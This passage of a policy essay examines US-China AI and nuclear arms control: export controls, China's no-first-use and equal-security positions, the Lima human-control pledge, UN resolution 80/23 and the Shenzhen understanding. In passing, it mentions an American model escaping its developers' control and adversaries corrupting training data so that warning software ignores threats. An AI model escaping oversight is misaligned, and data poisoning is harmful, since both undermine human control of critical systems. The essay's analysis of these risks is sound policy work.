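If Beijing would become serious only after a disaster, the Cuban comparison would support waiting, the option McGuire rejects. But the comparison is not quite as simple as he suggests. In 1959, three years before the crisis, Washington and Moscow had signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. They had also been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, so the crisis sped up a treaty that diplomats had already spent years on.

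China has also had a nuclear crisis. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites, and senior Chinese leaders left Beijing for fear of a strike. The crisis led to border talks and helped bring about China's opening to Washington, but it did not lead to arms control. A crisis is evidently not enough by itself, which is one more reason not to wait for one.

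The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026 was a much smaller scare, and within weeks Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue. The episode can't settle the argument, because Mythos was both an American advance and a common danger. McGuire's side can argue that Beijing agreed to talk because it saw a dangerous American advance, while supporters of dialogue can argue that both countries saw how exposed their banks and power grids were.

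### Three objections and McGuire's answers

Many Chinese officials already suspect that American talk of safety is a form of containment, and critics say that pressure proves them right. Kimmel cites an opinion article in Chinese state media that accuses the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. McGuire would answer that Beijing already believed this at Geneva, when the controls had more loopholes, and that friendlier treatment is unlikely to change its mind. This is partly right, but he openly proposes to hold China back until it accepts limits, so a Chinese official who read his article would find the suspicion largely confirmed, even if chips were kept off the agenda.

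Another objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry, which would end American leverage for good. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes Huawei as increasingly the center of Chinese AI now that Washington and American laboratories are cutting off chips, rented computers and distillation at once. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire argued that the controls are working and that AI chips differ from the industries China has mastered before. Epoch AI's forecast supports him until about 2030. After that the objection gets stronger, so his strategy has to produce an agreement within a few years.

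Critics also say that waiting for a bigger lead leaves today's dangers unmanaged. Brookings proposes that the two governments exchange technical good practice now, without negotiating anything and with export controls excluded from the talks. McGuire would accept almost the same talks, so the two sides disagree mostly about whether to tighten controls at the same time and how much to expect from the talks.

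He could also answer, more convincingly than his article does, that a wider gap between American and Chinese models would give banks and hospitals more time to repair their systems, even if Beijing never signed anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that Chinese models will soon be as capable as the American ones that worry officials today, and as dangerous if misused. Mythos appeared in April 2026. If Chinese models lag by eight months, an equivalent would arrive around the end of the year, whereas a lag of 18 months would give banks and hospitals until the autumn of 2027. A wider gap would not help against misuse of American models, or against an American model that escaped its developers' control.

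### The November chip rule as a test

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department filed a rule that closes several of the loopholes McGuire complains about. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, data centers abroad now need a license before they use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued the rule, says the Treasury and the National Security Council helped write it. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China.

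China protested at once. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked Washington to return to consultation.

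The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, reached their understanding on military AI. The tighter controls did not end the talks, but they probably did not produce the understanding either. Beijing had known for months that it would host the summit, and it gave up little that anyone could check.

A better test is whether China accepts burdensome commitments while the controls stay tight. It might agree to report failures in its own laboratories, or to hold back the weights of models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities. If Chinese negotiators asked for limits on American models in return, that would be close to what McGuire predicts. It would count against his view if China suspended the AI dialogue over chips, or if it made such commitments while the American lead was shrinking, since he thinks China will not make them while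 it hopes to catch up. The strongest evidence against him would be China still refusing to negotiate when the American lead was 18 months or more.

The effect on Chinese models will take time to appear, because Chinese companies trained the models they will release in early 2027 largely on computers they could use before the rule. Beijing's conduct will be visible sooner. The first signs will be whether it names staff for the incident line and whether it raises chips when Trump and Xi meet near Miami in December.

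## Beijing's case: equal security, no first use and access to technology

McGuire wants Washington to widen its lead before negotiating. Chinese officials instead want the stronger country to show restraint first and the weaker one to accept limits later. They base this on equal security, the idea that no country should make itself safer by leaving another more vulnerable. They first made this argument about nuclear weapons and now apply it to AI with few changes.

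China's foreign ministry set out its view of AI weapons in the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) and also covered civilian AI in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The fullest statement is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper that the State Council Information Office published in November 2025. It covers AI alongside nuclear weapons, missile defense and outer space. Chinese diplomats repeated its main points in October 2026 at the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

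### Restraint by the stronger side

China says in the white paper that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are legally binding and verifiable. Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, told the First Committee on October 16 that China's forces were on an entirely different scale from those of the United States and Russia. According to Xinhua, he called it unfair, unreasonable and unworkable to demand that China join three-way talks at this stage.

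Warhead numbers illustrate his objection. China has about 620 warheads, and the United States has about 3,700 in its military stockpile. If both cut by half, the United States would still have about six times as many, but China would have only about 310, which would be easier to destroy in a first strike.

Li did not apply the principle evenly. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) reports that he said the state with the largest arsenal should make deep cuts instead of pursuing "the world's most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent". That phrase comes from President Trump's national security strategy, which suggests Li meant the United States, but Russia has more warheads.

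China objects to missile defense for a similar reason. Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, attacked Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, in a speech covered by Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). Beijing fears that a shield could stop the few missiles it had left after a first strike. The same fear was behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, from which Washington withdrew in 2002.

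On AI, China's 2021 position paper similarly asks countries not to seek "absolute military advantage". It asks that weapons stay under human control, that people try to ensure they can suspend them at any time, and that governments regulate systems according to their risk, but it does not propose banning any particular weapon. Sun made the same points in October 2026, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). The wording hardly changed in those five years, despite enormous changes in the technology, and none of these documents sets a threshold for deciding whether a system breaks the rules.

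The demand for restraint also explains Beijing's dislike of transparency. A small nuclear force survives partly because an attacker doesn't know where all of it is, so publishing numbers and locations exposes China to more risk than it does the United States. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in Xiao and colleagues' June 2026 collection, warns that AI-assisted reconnaissance could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons before losing them.

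### No first use before rules for software

On October 16, 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances". A retired Chinese general quoted in The Japan Times (2024) calls this no-first-use pledge a "cornerstone" of Chinese nuclear strategy.

Beijing wants the other nuclear powers to match its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In January 1994 it sent the United States, Russia, Britain and France a draft treaty, and later that year China and Russia made that promise to each other. China again proposed a five-power pledge in July 2024, this time as either a treaty or a political statement. Li asked in October 2026 for early negotiations on a treaty, according to Xinhua's fuller Chinese report.

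The United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances, so Chinese commanders must fear an American first strike in any serious war, whatever software either side uses. Requiring a human to make the decision wouldn't remove that fear, because a human could still decide to strike first. From Beijing's point of view, a mutual no-first-use pledge therefore removes more danger than a rule about AI. The white paper reflects these priorities, since China proposes mutual no first use in the nuclear chapter but doesn't mention nuclear command in the passage on military AI. Qi Haotian connects the two subjects more directly and recommends mutual no first use as one remedy for the instability that AI may cause.

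### Technology and the UN

Chinese documents treat access to technology as part of the same bargain. China's 2021 position paper says countries should remove "man-made barriers" in science even as they regulate military AI more strictly. The 2023 initiative adds that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, and opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt its supply chain. Since 2021, China has sponsored General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful use of technology, which call for an end to undue restrictions on developing countries. Sun said China would submit another in 2026.

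An official who reads American policy this way will doubt American warnings about AI safety, because the same government limits China's access to chips. Three research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai make this argument in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), calling chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of whether each side is sincere about AI dialogue.

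The Fudan writers also explain why Beijing hesitated when Washington offered chips. Around the May summit, Washington reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. Its rules required the sellers to pay part of the revenue to the US government, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. The writers say accepting these terms could amount to recognizing Washington's authority over the supply chain. On this view, China wants the right to buy without American conditions, and a larger quota would not satisfy it.

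China's complaint about barriers is less persuasive because it imposes its own. In 2025 it began requiring licenses for exports of several rare earths that foreign manufacturers need, and it now restricts the travel of its AI researchers. In the white paper, China opposes the "abuse" of export controls but describes with approval how it has strengthened its own, so the disagreement is about whose controls serve a legitimate purpose.

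Beijing prefers to settle such questions at the UN. It supports discussions there on an international institution to govern AI, with a larger voice for developing countries, and it says that rules written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal ones. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and invited others to endorse, is a good example of what Beijing dislikes. Qi Haotian says the American and Chinese principles are not fundamentally at odds in spirit, and if he is right, much of the dispute is about who writes the rules.

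China has a fair point that countries won't feel bound by rules they had no part in writing. It also has advantages at the UN, including a Security Council veto and good relations with many developing countries. Some UN bodies are very slow, however. China insists that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the only proper place to negotiate a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, but any member of that body can block a decision, and it has not completed a treaty since the 1990s. The United States did not endorse a UN-centered approach after the 2024 Geneva talks and seemed wary even of words like "rules" and "standards", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

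### Chinese scholars around the May summit

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University was one of several Chinese scholars who published proposals around the time of the Beijing summit. She argued that the American story of an "AI race" hides how interconnected AI development is, weakens incentives for safety and deepens mistrust, so that one government may mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. She called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow steps such as parallel exercises and a channel for communicating about incidents.

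Her account of the race puts most of the responsibility on Washington, while Qi Haotian's is more even-handed. He notes that China has repeatedly denied seeking an AI arms race, but says that neither country is willing to look weak and that both want to use the technology to change the military balance in their favor. His view is hard to reconcile with the white paper, in which China says that it "does not and will not" take part in an AI arms race.

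*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by Concordia AI, summarizes the conditions for cooperation set out by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. Cai said exchanges on incidents and testing should be mutual, because China would not submit to assessment rules written by the United States alone. Cai also said the talks should stick to high-risk subjects and not become a closed club that leaves out poorer countries.

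Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants to build on Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge that humans will control nuclear decisions by inviting Britain, France and Russia to join it and then taking it to the UN. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) unrealistic, so he would also break nuclear systems down into steps and look for red lines at each one. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, argued that only China and the United States have the means to lead the world toward an effective system of rules, which is in tension with Cai's warning about a closed club.

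Scholars' articles are a good guide to Chinese policy when they repeat official phrases about human control or the UN, but a weaker one when they offer detailed ideas. Concordia AI says that such articles do not represent the government's position but help to shape the debate in China. Xiao and Sun's center also does commissioned research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, so its staff probably know what officials want to hear and may sometimes know what they are considering. No ministry has publicly adopted Sun's step-by-step red lines or Qi Haotian's template for a message about an AI incident, which would list the affected sector, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the problem. The September agreement on an incident channel does match what Xiao asked for in May, but the Americans proposed it.

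### A "minimum" force that has doubled

China says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires, but they have grown quickly. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) gives about 290 warheads in 2019 and 620 now, the second figure from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In July, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated about 600, with more in production. Since 2020 China has built about 320 missile silos in three desert fields. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

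Kimmel interprets this as a race for parity, but Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, thinks China is applying an old policy to a new adversary. China designed its nuclear force of the 1980s to hit Soviet cities and stopped building once it could do so. Very few of its weapons could reach the continental United States. After 2011, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and then judged that American precision weapons and missile defenses could leave China unable to retaliate reliably. Zhang says they set the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, and he thinks parity is out of reach.

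On this account, "minimum" refers to what would be left after an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders want 30 warheads to reach the United States after an American first strike. If the strike destroys 90 percent of the force and defenses stop half of the rest, they need 600 warheads. If better surveillance, perhaps with the help of AI, raises the share destroyed to 95 percent, they need 1,200, twice as many under the same policy.

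Zhang's explanation makes the buildup consistent with Chinese doctrine, but it also means that the word "minimum" sets no upper limit. American planners can see the silos filling but cannot tell when China will stop. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that China's white paper gave only a limited glimpse of the reasons for the buildup. As a result, each side regards its own strategy as a response to the other's and the other's as aggressive, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026). He sees little prospect of arms control agreements in the foreseeable future.

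### Can a no-first-use state launch on warning?

A country with a launch-on-warning posture fires its missiles when it detects an incoming attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This requires radars and satellites that can detect enemy launches. Countries with missiles in silos are tempted to adopt the posture because silos cannot move and are visible to satellites. In a 2015 defense white paper, China said for the first time that it was seeking better strategic early warning (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). In its 2025 white paper, it says it is improving both early warning and "rapid response". The Pentagon believes China has begun building a launch-on-warning capability, though Beijing has not said it would launch before an attack arrived.

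Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2021 that a launch-on-warning posture called China's no-first-use pledge into question, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022). The posture is formally consistent with the pledge, because China would launch only after the enemy had. But if Chinese sensors or the software that interprets them reported an attack that wasn't happening, China's leaders could start a nuclear war while believing they were retaliating.

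The weakest point in Beijing's claim about no first use and software is that a mutual pledge addresses a deliberate first strike but does nothing to prevent retaliation launched by mistake. The more China relies on launching quickly, the more AI's role in early warning matters, and the less a pledge can substitute for rules about that role. China's published safeguards don't solve this problem either. In the white paper, China describes strict technical controls against accidental and unauthorized launches and says that its units act only on orders from the Central Military Commission. Those measures would stop a rogue officer but would not help if the commission itself had received false information.

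American critics doubt the pledge for other reasons too. Pacific Forum (2025), a Hawaii-based research institute, argues that China brings up no first use to distract from awkward moments, such as its nuclear tests in 1994 and its current buildup. That may well explain the timing, but a government can keep a promise made for publicity. Others compare China with the Soviet Union, whose planners secretly prepared first-use options in the 1980s, as APLN's *It's Time to Talk About No First Use* mentions. China has repeated its promise unchanged for more than 60 years, but it has never had to keep it while losing a major war, which is when American strategists expect it to threaten nuclear use.

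A mutual no-first-use pledge would also require a bigger change from the United States than from China. The United States promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, and Japan fears that an unconditional American pledge would weaken that protection and embolden China's conventional forces. Pacific Forum has the same worry about Taiwan. China has no such allies to reassure and says it already follows the policy, so the pledge would formally require nothing new of it. Washington can therefore object to the mutual pledge much as Beijing objects to three-way cuts, on the grounds that equal terms can affect countries unequally.

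### Secrecy and the agreements Beijing wants

China wants the largest nuclear powers to make verifiable cuts, supports checks on nuclear material and biological weapons, and has accepted 701 inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. But it does not publish how many nuclear warheads it has. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks more detailed transparency about the arsenal was never likely.

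Li replied to critics in October that no single template suits every country and that states should decide for themselves what to disclose. He said openness about intentions and policies matters most in present conditions, and that no first use is the most useful form of it. But nobody can observe an intention, so a pledge reassures only people who already trust the government that makes it. American planners don't trust Beijing, so they look at its missile silos instead.

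China could preserve its secrecy under some agreements but not others. It could sign a mutual no-first-use treaty or accept a general principle of human control without disclosing anything. A ceiling on warheads would require it to reveal how many it has, and a limit on what AI does in its warning systems would require it to reveal something about those systems. Sun Chenghao concedes that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons will be hard to achieve soon, and he would start with less sensitive subjects.

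China has sometimes found a compromise between secrecy and transparency. In September 2024, it notified other countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Such notice makes a false alarm less likely without revealing where China's other missiles are.

The argument that openness hurts the weaker side also becomes less persuasive as China's arsenal grows. China could disclose the size of a force of 1,000 warheads, many of them on mobile missiles and submarines, much more safely than it could have disclosed the size of its 2019 force. China says it will join disarmament talks "when conditions are ripe", but the white paper gives no figure for how far Washington and Moscow must cut first. New START, the last treaty that limited their arsenals, has expired (Choi, 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still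 obliges both to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but sets no numbers or dates for the cuts that Beijing is waiting for.

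## The human-control pledge and the case that it constrains little

Beijing wants promises of no first use before it discusses rules for software, but it has accepted one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Skeptics say the pledge required no concession because neither leader intended to give up that control. They are largely right, but such a pledge can still be worth having.

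### How the two governments reached it

Washington had been looking for partners for such a statement since 2022. That August, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In May 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean of the State Department publicly asked China and Russia to make the same promise. He called it "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour" and hoped all five recognized nuclear powers would adopt it, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper.

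Neither country did so at the time. In July, China suspended its arms-control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September, about 60 countries endorsed a document on military AI in Seoul that repeated the American, British and French wording. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the United States, Britain and France were the only permanent members of the Security Council to sign it. Two months later, Xi accepted shorter wording in Lima.

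Jake Sullivan thinks Chinese officials suspect a trap in any American proposal to restrict a capability. If so, their suspicion may explain why such a short pledge took months to negotiate. No Chinese participant is known to have described the negotiation.

The wording is better evidence of how the bargaining went. Dean had asked for a statement like the American one, which covered the actions that inform a nuclear decision and those that carry it out, but the joint sentence covers neither. China had just declined to endorse the longer version in Seoul, so it probably objected to that wording here too, although it also dislikes endorsing documents that Western countries have drafted. The Americans may also have offered the short version because it was easier to get agreement on.

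The White House published the sentence in its account of the meeting, and the Chinese government's summary made the same point. The statements that nuclear powers issue individually vary a good deal in wording.

| Who and when | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Information, decision and execution |
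| United States and China, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| China, 2025 | Humans take "the ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons | Weapons in general |
| India, 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | The decision |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
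| United States, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | Information, decision and execution |

### What "the decision to use" leaves out

In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani (2026) of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, list the main functions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, managing the forces and executing commands. The Lima pledge covers only decision-making, and a military could use AI in all the others.

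Early-warning software can sort satellite and radar data and pick out what looks like a missile. Planning software can match weapons to targets and revise the plan as the enemy's mobile missiles move. Leaders choose among options that planners have already prepared, so whatever selects the targets strongly influences what "use" will mean. Software can also track which missiles are ready, suggest when to disperse them, and route orders around damaged communications. Dispersing missiles isn't using them, but an enemy watching by satellite could take it for preparation to use them.

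The pledge doesn't specify how much control a human must have. The Pentagon calls a human "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack a target until an operator has selected and authorized it. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated attack but does not have to approve it. American nuclear policy requires a human in the loop, but "human control" could arguably describe either arrangement.

It also matters when the human decides. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. The leaders could activate it during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with Moscow was lost, officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered a version without the officers. A government that built that version today could argue that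 the human who switched it on had decided to use nuclear weapons if those conditions were met.

The pledge doesn't mention AI, but this apparent gap may be an advantage. The wording applies equally to older automation, and neither government can escape it by arguing about whether a program counts as AI.

### An AI that launches, one that advises and one that filters

China would plainly break the pledge if it connected its warning satellites to its missile brigades through software that could fire as soon as it classified an attack as real. The only doubtful case is a Perimeter-like system that a leader turns on in advance. The American, British and French formula deals with that case better because it requires human involvement in carrying out the decision as well as in making it.

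Now suppose that the software only advises. Sensors report incoming missiles, and a leader with eight minutes to decide asks for options. The system ranks three, with immediate retaliation first, and estimates that waiting would mean losing 60 percent of the force. The leader approves the first option. A human made the decision, so neither government has broken the pledge, but nobody had time to check how the system produced the 60 percent estimate. RSIS warns that operators under pressure may rely too much on a model's recommendations because they seem more objective than a colleague's opinion.

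The third system only filters warning data, and it is the hardest of the three to judge. Suppose a country's satellites detect 100,000 heat sources a day, from wildfires to rocket tests, and the software never misses a real attack but mistakes one in ten million of the other heat sources for one. It will then raise a false alarm about every 100 days.

In peacetime, the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day might be one in a million. An alarm then has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of being real, and the officers on duty will rightly doubt it. During a war over Taiwan, leaders might put the daily chance of an attack at one in ten, which would make the same alarm about 92 percent likely to be real. If the daily chance is actually one in a thousand, the correct figure is about 9 percent. The software is as accurate as it was in peacetime, but a frightened leader has a much stronger reason to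 believe the alarm, and if that leader orders retaliation, a human will have controlled the decision throughout.

A filter can also remove the evidence that a skeptical officer needs. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off clouds triggered its sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed them. Software that merged satellite and radar data into a single score might be right more often than the old system, but an officer who saw only the score would have nothing to check it against.

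A total ban on AI in early warning would nevertheless be a mistake if AI made the filter more accurate. With a tenth as many errors, false alarms would come about every 1,000 days, and the 9 percent in the example would rise to about 50 percent. But it is hard to know whether a new filter is more accurate. RSIS points out that little data exists for training or testing such systems, and that an enemy could corrupt the data to make the software ignore certain threats.

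### Why skeptics think the pledge is empty

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the skeptics' case most fully. It argues that politicians do not give away the most important decision of their lives, so it was easy for Biden and Xi to forbid something neither would have considered. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch, and he wants machines that obey him.

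Militaries also have little need for AI in deciding on nuclear strikes, according to the essay. In conventional war, AI helps them find moving targets, hit them, check the damage and strike again. But most nuclear targets are large, and planners choose them years in advance. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the People's Liberation Army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since an army would be unlikely to advertise its most secret projects. The study also doesn't rule out AI in early warning, which the pledge allows anyway.

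Nobody can check whether the two countries are complying. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer is thinking about an alarm or approving it by habit. Chris McGuire also suspects that nuclear weapons are "a class of one", which would make China's signature on this pledge a poor guide to what else it would sign.

The essay's larger complaint is that worry about AI launching missiles distracts governments from human error. Convincing fake videos have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Governments can exaggerate a rival's AI, as Americans exaggerated the Soviet bomber and missile forces in the 1950s. Weapons that maneuver at high speed could cut the time leaders have to decide on a response from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. Deception, fear and haste could therefore lead a leader into nuclear war without any violation of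 the Lima pledge.

All this is a good argument for worrying about more than the pledge covers. But the skeptics' claim that decision time is shrinking is hard to reconcile with their claim that no leader would ever delegate. Soviet designers considered automatic retaliation because they feared an attack would come too fast for anyone to answer. Moscow kept the officers in the bunker, which supports the skeptics' view of what leaders want, but a government that expects only five minutes' warning may reconsider automatic retaliation.

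### What defenders can reply

The best reply is that it is easier to forbid something before anyone wants it. The pledge was easy to make in 2024 partly because generals did not trust AI with nuclear decisions. If models improve and warning times shrink, some officers will probably ask for faster and more automatic systems, and opponents of those systems will be able to cite the leaders' public commitment.

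That help matters more in China than in the United States. Congress wrote in the 2025 defense authorization act that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". American policy would therefore be much the same without the Lima pledge. China has no comparable public law, and its 2025 white paper was vaguer than what Xi agreed to in Lima. An officer in Beijing who wanted to automate retaliation would have to contradict Xi, which offers some protection as long as Xi does not change his mind.

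Defenders also hoped that the pledge would lead to detailed talks. Sun Chenghao's proposal to look for red lines at each step of a nuclear system is the kind of work they had in mind. Officials could start by agreeing whether "control" means approving an action or only being able to stop it, but so far they have not. For two years the skeptics have been right that the pledge has not led to such talks. The Arms Control Association's survey, last reviewed in July 2026, found no active discussions between the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle.

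Widening the pledge has gone better. All five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have now endorsed human control in some form, as have India and Pakistan. Pakistan urges every nuclear-armed state to do the same. It is hard to say how much of this the Lima pledge caused, since Britain, France and the United States had endorsed human control two years earlier. Russia will be the hardest to bring into a common text. In comments to the UN in late 2024, it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The five recognized powers have also had an official dialogue on nuclear risks for experts and young scholars since 2009, but the Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that it did not cover AI.

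### Resolution 80/23

In 2025, after consultations that began in July, Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly with a much broader text. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), known as resolution 80/23, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole. That covers the software that filters warnings as well as the decision to launch. The Assembly also urged nuclear powers to publish doctrines under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and invited them to report voluntarily on how they do this. The resolution is not legally binding.

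The Assembly's First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on December 1 by 118 to 9, also with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The Assembly had "taken note" of the Lima pledge in the preamble and urged other states to make similar declarations, but neither government that made the pledge voted for the text.

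France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered for Britain and the United States, gives one reason for opposing the resolution, which is that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. It then repeats the three governments' own promise from 2022. The preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament and verification, not for running nuclear forces more safely. The filter example shows that this is a real omission, but it seems a slight reason to vote against a principle the three governments say they already follow. They may also have disliked the idea of countries without nuclear weapons supervising those that have them.

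Russia raised more fundamental objections, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate called the initiative premature because countries have no shared definition of AI or human control, and said the nuclear powers should discuss the subject first, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. The lack of definitions is a problem, but the nuclear powers are not holding those talks, so Russia's position amounts to an indefinite delay.

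According to RSIS, China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers. Its usual objections to transparency probably mattered too, because the Assembly was asking governments to publish doctrine and describe their safeguards. By abstaining, China avoided endorsing that request without the embarrassment of opposing a text that cites Xi's promise with approval.

India, another abstainer, said humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. It added that AI might improve command systems and that nobody should stigmatize a whole technology. Japan also abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. Some supporters also had complaints, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland found the text too general about what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular, and Egypt regretted that Mexico had given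 up much of its original ambition and that the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back".

The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. It is unclear whether that session has voted on a successor text. A Chinese vote in favor would be the most informative result, because it would extend Beijing's public position beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons to the systems that inform that decision.

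### The Shenzhen understanding

In November 2026 the Trump administration announced something that sounded much broader. The day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military uses of "SI", the administration's name for all AI. The interview, which Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, contains three versions of the agreement:

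- Humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These would restrict very different things. Suppose a Chinese commander orders a blockade of Taiwan and sends out a swarm of drones, whose software picks out a frigate and sinks it. The first version would require someone to be involved in choosing the frigate, while the third would require only the commander's original order. What the second would require depends on whether sinking one frigate is a "major" action, and the two sides might disagree about that.

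All three versions go far beyond nuclear weapons. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas armed forces use AI in conventional operations every day. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, or about one every four minutes, and AI helped to analyze and assign them, according to AI Frontiers. A person can be "involved" at that pace by approving lists that a machine has drawn up. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised in Lima, so the new understanding may require less of people even though it covers far more military activity.

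The pledge is also less well documented. Reuters cited only Bessent's interview, not a joint text. In Xinhua's account, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, a general principle for AI that China has applied to weapons since 2021. That account doesn't include Bessent's language about major military actions. The two accounts are compatible, and Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately. But a Chinese officer who read only Xinhua's account would not learn of any new limit on what the military may do.

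Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip and said that competition over AI would not affect it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. To apply it, the two militaries would have to decide what counts as a major action and whether a general order to attack is enough human involvement. They would also need to agree on exceptions, because warships already carry defensive guns that can fire at incoming missiles without human approval. Before any of that, the two governments would have to publish the same wording of what they agreed, as they did after Lima.

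## Whether Chinese experts and officials share the concern about AI risk

Promises to keep AI under human control would be more credible if the people making them feared losing that control. Many Chinese scientists do fear it, and Chinese regulators have warned of the danger in stronger terms each year since 2024. Party leaders now mention the risk too, though it is harder to tell what they mean. But negotiators need to know whether this concern outweighs China's wish to catch up with the United States, and there is little evidence that it does.

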